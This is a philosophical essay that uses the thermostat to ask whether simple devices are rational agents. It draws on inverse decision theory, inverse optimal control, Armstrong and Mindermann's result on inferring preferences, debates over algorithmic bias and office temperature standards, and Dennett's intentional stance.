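The thermostat contains the numbers 19 and 21 but not K or c, and it does none of this arithmetic. It can still be rational in the weak sense, which doesn't require a device to represent the standard it meets.

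### Working backwards from the rule

If costs determine a rule, an observer can try to work backward from the rule to the costs. Someone who finds a two-degree band might infer that K is 1.67c for somebody.

Laidlaw and Russell study this inference for decisions between two options and call it inverse decision theory. In their running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the doctor treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 0.1 and nobody below that, the doctor acts as if missing a heart attack were nine times as bad as treating someone who isn't having one. The observer estimates the threshold by finding the probability at which the decisions switch. The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/(d × ε), where ε is the precision wanted and d is the density of cases near the threshold.

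Uncertain cases are therefore the informative ones. Nobody quarantines a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so we learn nothing from that decision about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. Similarly, if the freeze forecast were always 0 or 1, the devices in the house and the shed would behave identically, and an observer couldn't tell that one had a threshold of 0.1 and the other 0.5.

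Control engineers had been asking a similar question since the 1960s. They usually start with an objective function and look for the controller that minimises it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started with an optimal policy and looked for the objective functions that lead to it. A year later Kalman posed the problem of finding every objective function for which a given control rule is optimal, and solved it for a restricted class of systems. The field is now called inverse optimal control.

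A heater with adjustable power makes a small example. Let x be the room's deviation from its target, and let u be the heater's power above or below the level that would hold the room at the target. Suppose the room leaks heat in such a way that

dx/dt = −x + u,

and that the controller follows the rule u = −kx. A larger k means a stronger response. As costs, allow only those of the form qx² + ru², added up over all future time, where q is a non-negative weight on deviation and r is a positive weight on effort. The problem is to find the q and r for which a given k is best.

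Write the lowest possible future cost, starting from a deviation x, as Px². Under the best control, the cost incurred at each moment exactly matches the fall in the cost still to come, so the lowest value that any u can give to

qx² + ru² + 2Px(−x + u)

is zero. The expression is lowest at u = −(P/r)x, which means that P = rk. Putting that back in and setting the result to zero gives

q/r = k² + 2k.

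A controller with k = 2 is therefore best for someone who weights squared deviation eight times as heavily as squared effort. As with the threshold, the controller determines only the ratio of the weights. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best controller unchanged, and that most studies remove the ambiguity by fixing one of the weights in advance.

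With k = −0.5, the controller adds heat when the room is already too warm, but so weakly that the leak still brings the room back to its target. The formula gives q/r = −0.75, and no permitted pair of weights has a negative ratio, so this stable controller isn't the best one for any cost of the allowed form. It also makes the room more sensitive to draughts. A steady draught that would cool an uncontrolled room by one degree cools this one by two, whereas with k = 2 the room cools by only a third of a degree.

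Kalman's central theorem generalises this. A stable control rule is optimal if and only if its return difference has a size of at least one at every frequency. The return difference compares the system with and without its feedback. Roughly, the condition means that the feedback never makes the system more sensitive to variations in its parts. A controller can fail this test, so calling one optimal conveys some information about it.

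The test can rule out some control systems because Kalman restricted the costs beforehand to quadratic ones with constant weights. He also considered only linear systems with a single control variable, so the theorem doesn't cover an on-off thermostat, which isn't linear. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, explain that without some restriction on the loss, any control system is optimal under some loss, even an unstable one.

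Obermayer and Muckler wanted to find out what human operators optimise when they steer a system by hand. They proposed excluding any definition of optimality that control engineers would universally consider undesirable or impractical. This is sensible, but it relies on engineers' judgments of what is worth wanting, which an observer can't find in the operator's movements. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the hypothesis that operators optimise.

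### Every policy maximises something

The unrestricted version of the problem can be solved without calculation, because every policy (the full rule that assigns an action to each input) maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 point whenever the device does what the policy prescribes and 0 points otherwise. A device that follows the policy earns a point at every step, which is the most it could earn.

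An observer can assign a goal to a thermostat that keeps the room near 20 degrees, and just as easily to one whose switch has jammed in the "off" position, which perfectly achieves the goal of never heating. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that just twitches. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees, so that an observer can attribute to it the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The paper adds that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any system, because no action then does better than any other.

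Requiring consistency does not rule out any of these if a utility function can range over whole histories. Suppose a person prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, they have the fruit they started with and three pennies less. No utility function over fruit alone can account for this behaviour, but one over whole histories can, because the person may enjoy trading in circles.

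A working thermostat could also be accused of going round in circles. It switches the heater on and off and, apart from slight wear on its contacts, returns to the state it was in two and a half hours earlier. It can be defended because the temperature during the cycle matters to the people in the room. So before accusing a system of going round in circles, someone has to say which features of its history count.

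Once someone has said so, the jammed thermostat no longer does well. The working thermostat costs about 1c an hour by the cost formula for the band, with K at 1.67c. The jammed one costs 36c an hour if it lets the room fall to 14 degrees. It would still do well under a utility function that rewards inaction, but nobody who installs a thermostat has that utility function.

A device is not a rational agent merely because it behaves *as if* it maximised some utility function, since everything behaves that way. The description is informative only when the behaviour could have failed to maximise the utility function in question.

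### Why behaviour doesn't fix both goals and competence

With enough observation, someone who allows for a system's mistakes might still hope to learn both its goals and how well it pursues them. People don't always do what is best for them, yet we can often work out what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a value to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is very short, because a planner can ignore the reward function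 and simply output π.

Several pairs fit the thermostat perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| high when costs from wear and discomfort are low | chooses the best policy |
| high when those costs are high | chooses the worst policy |
| zero whatever happens | ignores the reward and follows the rule |
| 1 for following the rule, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

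The second pair reverses both the goal and the competence of the first. It describes a thermostat that aims to make the room uncomfortable and consistently does the opposite. This description sounds absurd, but it predicts every switch on or off as accurately as the ordinary one does.

The ambiguity is worse than the two kinds known from earlier work on inferring rewards. One is scale, which is harmless because doubling a reward doesn't change which outcomes are better. The other arises when an observer has seen too few situations, and seeing more can resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so further observation can't resolve the ambiguity they describe.

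This matters in practice if someone intends to help the system get what it wants. A helper who accepted the second row of the table would open the windows in January. Acting cautiously wouldn't remove the risk. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Running the planner from the simplest fitting pair on its reward produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair, in which the reward is 1 for following the rule and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. The degenerate pair therefore can't be much more complex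 than the simplest one. Reversing both reward and planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate a sensible goal from its opposite.

They also argue that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records only what people pay, so somebody has to decide how much of the price is due to bias and how much to a liking for chocolate.

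This last part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative reasons, such as that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest code. The sign-flipped pair is harder to rule out this way, because any reasonable language can express a minus sign briefly.

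Simplicity is a more direct reason not to attribute goals to a thermostat. The rule "on below 19, off above 21, otherwise no change" is shorter than an account that adds two quantities to minimize, the room's heating and cooling rates, and a search for the best temperature band. Whether brevity is the right test for describing a device as an agent is a separate question.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which observation alone can't supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

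Laidlaw and Russell's more hopeful results fit this conclusion. They show that an observer can sometimes recover exact preferences even from a doctor who decides imperfectly, assuming the doctor uses the best rule within some limited set, such as the rules that ignore certain test results. That is a substantive assumption about how the doctor goes wrong, and it excludes a doctor who wants patients to die but repeatedly fails to bring that about.

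### What is left of "rational"

Following a threshold can still be rational in the sense that the behaviour fits a goal someone has specified independently of it. Suppose a homeowner decides, before buying a thermostat, that the wear from one cycle is as bad as an hour and forty minutes at one degree off target. By that measure, the combined wear and discomfort per hour is 42% higher with a one-degree band than with a two-degree band, and far higher with a jammed device than with either. These comparisons are informative because each could have come out differently.

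The specification can come from many places. Laidlaw and Russell mention that guidelines exist on how emergency doctors should trade off treatment errors, so an observer could estimate a doctor's threshold and compare it with the guideline. Suppose the guideline implies treating when the risk of a heart attack reaches 0.1, and the doctor starts treating at 0.3. The observer can establish that the doctor's decisions fall short of the guideline without knowing why. The doctor may give missed heart attacks less weight than the guideline does, or may weigh the errors the same way but underestimate the risk. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns only when the observer tries to decide between these two explanations from the decisions alone.

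Independence is easy to lose in practice. Obermayer and Muckler describe engineers who tried one cost function after another until the resulting controller looked good. The final controller was optimal for its official cost function, but this was no evidence of its quality, because the engineers had chosen the function to produce a controller they liked. The evidence was their judgement, formed on other grounds, that the controller behaved well.

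Rationality in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to a goal. The same two-degree thermostat is rational relative to one ratio of wear to discomfort and slightly wasteful relative to another. The argument's missing premise was that the machine's actions suit *its* goals. A calculation like the one for the band can show that the actions suit a goal, but K and c, which represent that goal in the calculation, don't come from the thermostat.

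## Whether the decision and its biases belong to the designer

People set the trade-offs behind a thermostat's temperature band, so perhaps the decision to turn on the heater is also theirs, and the device merely carries it out.

### Decisions made in advance

In *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, Robin Hill, who teaches philosophy at the University of Wyoming, applies this view to every program. Hill objects to news stories that describe machines as making biased decisions. A program assigns values, evaluates expressions and jumps from one instruction to another. The code determines every step, even when the program generates "random" numbers, so the program never chooses anything. It "implements decisions made elsewhere", so it can't make biased decisions.

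Hill would like people to translate claims that a machine "decides" something. When they say that COMPAS, a program that scores offenders, "decides" that one offender is more likely than another to commit a further crime, they should mean that the company's staff selected and weighted certain factors in advance, and that these factors give the first offender a higher number. Likewise, "the thermostat decided to turn on the heat" would mean that someone had decided the heat should come on below 19 degrees, and the reading was 18.7. Hill admits that such translations are clumsy. English has many neutral verbs for what a car does, as in "the fuel line clogged", but hardly any for what a program does.

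Hill argues that a program's outcome is implied by what its programmers wrote, even when it seems to go beyond anything they decided. Programmers often can't foresee what a complicated set of conditions will produce. Trading programs, for example, can trigger one another and cause a crash that nobody planned, but someone had decided beforehand that it made sense to sell a stock after it fell by a certain percentage. Hill adds that a real decision made at the time of the sale would have taken the circumstances into account.

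Deep learning, in which a program adjusts its own numerical weights to fit examples, is a harder case for this view because nobody writes the resulting rule. Hill replies that designers chose which inputs to match with which outputs, or at least planned to look for regularities in the data. That is true, but it doesn't show that the decision is the designers'. A manager who trains a new assistant with examples also chooses the examples, and we don't conclude that the assistant decides nothing.

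Whether a machine is deterministic doesn't settle whether it makes decisions. A thermostat with a speck of radioactive material that occasionally flipped its switch would be unpredictable, but no closer to making a decision. And if physics turned out to determine everything people do, most of us would still say that people make decisions.

The stronger part of Hill's case concerns when someone makes a decision. Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, describes a person who, after several soakings, resolves to take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30%, and from then on checks a phone each morning and follows the rule. Williamson holds that the person made the decision when adopting the rule, and can't blame the phone for a soaking. By the threshold formula, a 30% rule treats leaving the umbrella at home on a wet day as about 2.3 times as bad a mistake as carrying it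 on a dry one. That ratio comes from the person, and the phone contributes only the forecast. Williamson adds that an advantage of such rules is that one can check how well they do, which is hard with a fresh hunch every morning.

With the umbrella, the same person adopts the rule and follows it. A thermostat follows a rule that several people helped to set. An engineer decided that cold should turn the heat on and how wide the temperature band should be, and the owner chose 20 degrees. If the heater came on at ten past three this morning, one could call this a joint decision, to which the engineer contributed an understanding of the problem and the owner contributed the values. This sounds odd, but people talk about committees in a similar way. If a committee adopts a rule in March that excludes an applicant in June, people will say that the committee turned the applicant down.

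Saying that the engineer or the owner decided to turn on the heater at ten past three is even odder if the engineer had died by then and the owner was asleep. It seems better to say that they decided on a rule, and that nobody decided to turn on the heater at that moment. Hill could accept this, but then it isn't quite right to say that the decision to switch it on belongs to the designer, because nobody made that decision.

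### What the designer knows and the device doesn't

The designer's case can also be put in terms of models. An engineer designing a thermostat has to know that the heat should come on when the room is cold, not when it is warm, and that the heater is powerful enough for the house. The thermostat contains none of this knowledge. In control engineering, a model is a set of quantities whose relations to one another match relations in the world, so it can be used to make predictions. Some controllers contain a model of what they control, but a simple thermostat has only one quantity that varies with the temperature and a rule, "on below 19, off above 21", that doesn't describe anything outside the device.

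If a candle warms the thermostat's sensor by five degrees, the thermostat will keep the sensor between 19 and 21 degrees while the room stays between 14 and 16. On a summer day, the room may reach 27 degrees with the heater off. The device registers no failure in either case because it has no expectation that could turn out wrong.

Once the thermostat exists, the engineer's reasoning also plays no further part in its operation. Let M be a full description of the mechanism, R the reasoning of the person who designed it, and B what the device will do in given conditions. Then

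P(B | M, R) = P(B | M).

Probabilistically, the mechanism M screens off the engineer's reasons R, so someone who knows the mechanism learns nothing more about the device's behaviour from hearing why the engineer chose it. The heater would still come on at 19 if the engineer forgot those reasons or had been wrong about why the design works.

The natural objection is that thermostats don't keep rooms comfortable by luck. Few of the many ways to connect a sensor to a heater keep a room near 20 degrees, and somebody found one of them by reasoning. A commuter might compare several routes to work once and then take the best one for years without reconsidering. We would still call the daily drive rational, although the commuter is acting on a stored, or cached, conclusion. By the same standard, a thermostat is indirectly rational, because it carries out a conclusion that somebody reached by reasoning.

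Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions, much like the two Dretske separated. The mechanism explains how the thermostat works, and its history explains why it has this rule and not a useless one. The equation above also applies only to someone who knows M. A buyer who can't open the case but knows that a competent engineer designed it can predict quite well that the heat will come on when the room is cold.

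But the commuter still has the purpose that the first comparison of routes served, and so can compare them again if the road closes, and would eventually notice if the usual turning led steadily away from the office. The thermostat has only the result of a comparison, without its purpose. If an electrician mistakenly connects an air conditioner to the wire that used to run to the heater, the thermostat will turn on the cooling at 19 degrees on the next cold evening and leave it running as the room gets colder.

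So the engineer was rational to build the rule into a device that controls a heater, but that doesn't enable the device to tell when the rule has stopped making sense.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Hill's other conclusion, that programs can't be biased, depends on what bias is. The word has at least three meanings here.

Bias can mean prejudice, which is somebody's unfair attitude. It can also mean systematic error. A temperature sensor's bias in this sense is its average reading minus the true temperature. Or it can mean that someone has set a threshold to favour one mistake over another. The device that protects the pipes of an empty house heats at a 10% chance of a burst, so it will often heat on nights when the pipes would have been fine, even if the probabilities it forecasts are perfectly accurate.

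The last two biases can cancel out. If a sensor reads two degrees high, an owner who knows this can set the dial to 22 to keep the room at 20. Someone who measured only the room's temperature would find no bias, although inspecting the device would reveal both.

Hill's inference works for prejudice. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, list what a system would need to be biased the way a person can be. It must represent alternatives explicitly, reason about which of them fit its norms, use that reasoning to choose, and carry out the choice intentionally. They say that a system that can't represent alternatives only maps inputs to outputs, as a thermostat does. They also quote the psychologist Gordon Allport, for whom a person who can correct mistaken judgements in the light of new evidence isn't prejudiced. Prejudice involves resisting evidence, which a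 thermostat can't do because it has no means of considering evidence. Bridewell and colleagues propose to keep "bias" as a technical word for both people and machines and to reserve "prejudice" for people.

The inference fails for bias in the sense of systematic error, because a bathroom scale that reads a kilogram heavy is biased although it decides nothing. Hill is right that the program didn't set its own thresholds, but they are in the program, and an inspector can still find them there after the person who chose them has left the company.

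A program can also have a lean that nobody chose. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Friedman and Nissenbaum, sorts the biases of computer systems by where they come from. They are concerned with bias that unfairly disadvantages people, but their categories suit milder cases too. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, summarises the categories, and a thermostat can illustrate each one:

| Source of the bias | Meaning | Example |
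| --- | --- | --- |
| pre-existing | it was already present in society or in the people who made the system | an engineer takes 20 degrees from a survey that only reached people in suits |
| technical | it comes from the limits or details of the technology | the program drops the decimals from each reading |
| emergent | it appears when people use the finished system | the owner starts working in a cold attic, and the sensor is in the hall |

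Dropping the decimals raises the temperature at which the heater turns off. A room at 18.9 degrees gives a reading of 18, so the heater comes on below 19, as intended. But a room at 21.9 gives a reading of 21, which isn't above 21, so the heater stays on until the room reaches 22. The actual band is therefore 19 to 22, and its centre has moved from 20 to 20.5. The programmer may not want a warmer house and may never notice the change.

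Hill would say that this follows from what the programmer wrote, and it does, but nobody decided on 22 degrees. A program can do something its programmer never decided on, just as an author can contradict themselves without deciding to. Hill grants that algorithmic bias often doesn't look deliberate. If it isn't, then not everything a program does implements a decision made elsewhere.

The categories can be hard to apply. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys so that a city could send repair crews. Richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so reported more bumps. One could call this bias pre-existing because the inequality existed before the app, technical because the app needed a smartphone, or emergent because the designers had expected different users.

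### Whether an algorithm can be biased

Other computer scientists share Hill's conclusion, and "algorithms cannot be biased" has become a slogan. They usually argue that algorithms are mathematical abstractions and so can't hold prejudices. Bridewell and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote that learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist "any more than the formula y = ax + b can". The dispute became bitter in June 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Stinson recounts that this led to a public argument with Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI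 ethics team.

Bridewell and colleagues try to reduce to absurdity the slogan that algorithms cannot be biased. Many AI researchers also believe that people are algorithms, and the two beliefs together imply that people cannot be biased, which is plainly false. The argument works only against those who hold both beliefs, and Searle, for one, would deny that people are algorithms. But it does show that the word "algorithm" is being used in two senses. It can mean an abstract procedure, which has no attitudes, or a procedure that has already learned from the world, as a person has, and that may well be biased. Bridewell and colleagues narrow the slogan to the claim that general learning algorithms have no *social* bias before they are given any data.

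The slogan is false for systematic error, which can occur even when the data is perfect. Bridewell and colleagues give the example of a program that fits a straight line to points on the curve y = x². The best line by least squares is y = x − 1/6 when the points are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. This line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. More data will not help, because the error comes from allowing only straight lines.

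Stinson argues that algorithms can also be unfair in themselves, if we understand an algorithm as a set of rules for a task. Alphabetical order is harmless for sorting people into queues at a conference. But in 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z waited two extra weeks, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. LeCun's remedy of fixing the data would not have helped, because the data were the children's own surnames.

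Another of Stinson's examples is k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups. It places k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose an office has two zones, each with its own thermostat, and a program picks the set-points from a survey of all 82 employees. Forty like 19 degrees, forty like 23 and two like 27. Each person will sit in the zone set closer to the temperature they prefer.

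With k = 2, the method sets the zones to 19 and about 23.2 degrees, for a total squared gap of 30.5. This leaves the two people who like 27 almost four degrees too cold. Giving those two their own zone would put the other eighty people at 21 and raise the total to 320, so the method never does it. A different rule would minimise the larger of two average squared gaps, one for the eighty and one for the two. It would set the zones to 19 and about 25.3, leaving the two people 1.7 degrees too cold and the forty who like 23 about 2.3 degrees too warm.

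The survey reached everyone and recorded every preference correctly, so the lean towards the majority comes from the rule. The lean need not reflect the designer's attitude towards people who like 27 degrees, since adding up squared gaps is a routine choice. Whether it is unfair is a separate question, and some would say it isn't, because forty people shouldn't be uncomfortable for the sake of two.

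Much of the argument over the slogan goes away if, like Stinson, we separate where a bias is from who is responsible for it. The lean in the office is in the rule for choosing set-points. Any responsibility for it lies with people. Hill reasonably worries that phrases like "biased algorithm" will excuse those people, but we can say where a fault is without blaming the thing that has it, just as a mechanic can say that the fault is in the brakes without excusing the manufacturer.

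### The case of the cold office

A dispute about office thermostats shows how hard it can be to locate a bias. In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* (2015), Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt examined the standards engineers use for indoor temperatures. These standards are based on a model of comfort from the 1960s. One of the model's main variables is metabolic rate, which determines how much heat a body produces. Its standard value comes from an average man. According to Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt, this value may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%. In their experiment, 16 young women doing light office work had a metabolic rate significantly below the standard value, according to HealthDay's *Your office temperature settings may have a gender bias*.

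(An overestimate of 35% means that the true rate is 1/1.35, or 74%, of the assumed one, which is 26% lower. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* gives a larger difference, with women's rate 20 to 35% below men's.)

Someone who produces less heat than the standard assumes should need a warmer room. If the standard's temperatures depended on the man's metabolic rate, they would be too cold for most women, and this could happen even if nobody held a view about women. Press reports concluded that the temperatures were too cold for most women. *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015) reported that women preferred temperatures close to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and men closer to 70, but added that the sample was too small for real conclusions.

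REHVA, a European federation of heating and ventilation associations, replied that the error did not affect the recommended temperatures. The standards rest on experiments in which equal numbers of men and women sat in similar light clothing and reported when they were comfortable. In one experiment with 32 men and 32 women, men preferred 25.0 degrees Celsius on average and women 25.1. In a larger set of results, the figures were 25.4 and 25.8. Metabolic rate served only as a label for the kind of activity. ASHRAE, the American engineering society behind one of the standards, made the same point. Architect Magazine's *Reframing the Battle of the Thermostats* reports that ASHRAE counted more than 1,000 test subjects, half of them women.

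If this account is right, the standard is like the sensor that reads two degrees high in a house where the owner has set the dial to 22. One input is wrong for women, but the error does little harm because women's own reports of comfort helped set the temperatures. REHVA also pointed out that the 2015 experiment had no comparison group of men.

However, women do seem to be colder at work. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 office buildings in the United States. About 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, compared with a limit of 20% in the standards, and nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied were women. Women's odds of dissatisfaction were about 1.8 times men's. Men made only 24% of the complaints about cold offices in summer. Because the survey respondents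 had selected themselves, the researchers also collected 16,791 Twitter posts about cold offices. They estimated that women wrote 66% of these posts and made up 55% of American Twitter users.

The likely cause is that buildings don't follow the standard. The standard allows for warmer offices in summer than in winter, but REHVA cites a 2009 study of 100 office buildings that found an average of 22.9 degrees in summer and 23.4 in winter. Parkinson and colleagues couldn't establish the causes from their data, but they suggest badly configured air conditioning and set-points that are lower than necessary, which suit men better. REHVA also lists men in heavy suits controlling the thermostat as a possible reason.

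Later work on physiology hasn't settled how much the sexes differ. In *Implications of lower indoor temperatures* (2023), Rupp, Piil and colleagues tested men and women they had identified as sensitive or resilient to cold. The sensitive group had an 18% lower resting metabolic rate. The temperature that felt neutral differed by 0.9 degrees between the sexes, but Rupp and colleagues found no sex difference in how people perceived temperature. They concluded that current set-points may disadvantage cold-sensitive people of both sexes.

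*The thermoneutral zone in women takes an "arctic" shift compared to men* compared healthy young women and men at 17 to 31 degrees to find the temperature below which the body has to produce extra heat. ScienceAlert gives this as roughly 22 degrees for women, a degree lower than for men. But Vellei, Pallubinsky and Khovalyg (2025) reviewed the literature in *Do women feel colder by nature?* and found that women feel significantly colder than men in cold surroundings. They also say that comfort models rest primarily on men's responses, which seems inconsistent with REHVA's account. Kingma has since told National Geographic that the sexes' ideal temperatures overlap hugely, and that differences in clothing and activity matter more than metabolism.

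The evidence that American offices are too cold for many women is therefore much better than the evidence that an average man's metabolism is the reason. A thermostat might be set to 22 degrees because of a faulty formula, because the manager wears a wool suit, or to make up for a badly placed vent, and one can't tell which from the setting alone. One has to investigate the building and the people in it to find out whose bias it is, if it is anyone's.

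Even a perfect standard would leave some bias. The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here?* notes that the engineer Ole Fanger, who developed the comfort model, found in his experiments that no office environment would satisfy everyone. The 2015 press report suggested 72.5 degrees Fahrenheit, the midpoint between men's and women's preferences, which gives the two groups equal weight. In an office of 80 men and 20 women with those preferences, giving each person equal weight would set the temperature at the average preference, 71. Someone has to choose a temperature, whether or not they consider how it weights people's preferences.

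### Goals that come from somewhere else

A thermostat could still be an agent even if all its goals and biases came from people, by choice or by accident, because people didn't choose their first goals either. Evolution gave them a liking for sweet food, and their parents and teachers gave them many of their ideas about what is worth doing. If a decision always belonged to whoever or whatever supplied the goal behind it, hardly any decision would belong to the person who made it.

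The screening-off equation also applies to people. Given a complete description of someone's brain and surroundings, facts about their upbringing would not help predict what they will do next. People don't infer from this that the upbringing made no difference, or that the parents make the person's decisions.

What a product does can also differ greatly from what its maker wants. A liking for sweetness spread because it led our ancestors to calories, but a person who enjoys a diet drink isn't failing at anything they were trying to do. An engineer may design thermostats to earn a living, but the thermostats regulate temperature. It is imprecise to say that either the person or the thermostat "inherits" a goal.

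Something can be an agent even if someone deliberately gave it its goals. Parents may work for years to make a child punctual, but when the grown child leaves the house at eight to catch a train, leaving is the child's action, not the parents'. One might therefore grant that someone deliberately set the thermostat to 20 degrees, while evolution gave people goals without intending to and so without having owned them first, and still deny that this difference rules out the thermostat as an agent.

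Bridewell and colleagues point to a better difference, which is that people can examine what they have learned and rebel against it, so their actions are "susceptible to veto by reason". Someone whose parents taught them always to finish their plate can decide that this is a bad habit and stop. They will probably judge the habit by some other value, such as health, which they also got from somewhere. But they have several goals and can use some to criticise others, whereas a thermostat makes only one comparison and has nothing to criticise it with.

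Engineers could build something like a veto. Bridewell and colleagues describe a system in which one level ranks the options according to its training data and a second checks them against explicit norms. They think such a design would provide all the capacities on their list except intentional action. The designers would still supply the norms, but that alone isn't an objection if a person can reject part of their upbringing by standards they also inherited. A thermostat with the rule "never heat while a window is open" has a veto only in a very limited sense. The rule can block the heater, but nothing in the device can assess whether blocking it is a good idea when the window is stuck open and the pipes are about to freeze.

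Still, the power to veto may be too strict a requirement for agency. A cat presumably can't review its instinct to hunt, yet most people would say that the cat, not natural selection, stalks the bird. The power to veto seems better suited to deciding when to hold someone responsible for what they do. Neither the cat nor the thermostat chose its goals, so if the cat acts and the thermostat doesn't, the reason must lie in how each of them works now.

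## When it is justified to describe a device as an agent

People knew that cats hunt long before anyone understood a cat's brain. They learned it by watching cats, and could use it to predict where a cat would wait and what it would chase. Perhaps all that is needed for a cat or a device to be an agent is that describing it as one is a good way to predict what it does.

### Dennett's intentional stance

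Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three ways of predicting a system. A cook takes the physical stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner from what is in it and how heat affects it. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. Anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring from the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only the physical stance will work.

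The intentional stance is for cases where even a system's design is too complicated to use for predicting its behaviour. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a working rule, Dennett assumes that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because they correctly believe that a clever and honest friend told it to them.

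The strategy is easy to apply to a thermostat. It senses the temperature in a hall, and its purpose is to keep the house near 20 degrees. On a cold night it ought to believe that the hall is too cold and want the hall warmer, so it should turn on the boiler, which it does.

Dennett claims that if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He sees no point in trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that we merely find it useful to treat as if they did. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds the weaker view that, if we take this criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. The difference matters for thermostats because what we find inside the case can outweigh that evidence, whereas on Dennett's view there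 is nothing further to find.

The claim seems to count too many things as agents. Dennett himself points out that one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to match, so the strategy gives us no new predictive power.

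This answer raises a problem about people. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Ascribing beliefs to us would give them no extra predictive power, so it might seem that for them we are not believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials the phone to order 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether the stance succeeds is an objective matter.

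Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but argues that they have little content. If the same mechanism were connected to a different sensor and a valve, it could regulate the water in a tank. Strictly, then, the thermostat believes only that something is too F, where F could be "cold" or "empty".

Suppose engineers give a simple thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating. Eventually we can't imagine another setting in which it would work, and Dennett is then willing to say that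 it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He thinks there is "no magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to such a device, or from there to us.

For the simple thermostat, though, the stance probably fails the same test that it failed for the lectern. The thermostat described earlier turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees with the heater on, an agent that wants the room at 20 should turn the heater off, but the thermostat leaves it on. An observer can correct the prediction by adding that the thermostat counts anything from 19 to 21 as good enough and dislikes switching, but the observer would only know to add this if they already knew the rule.

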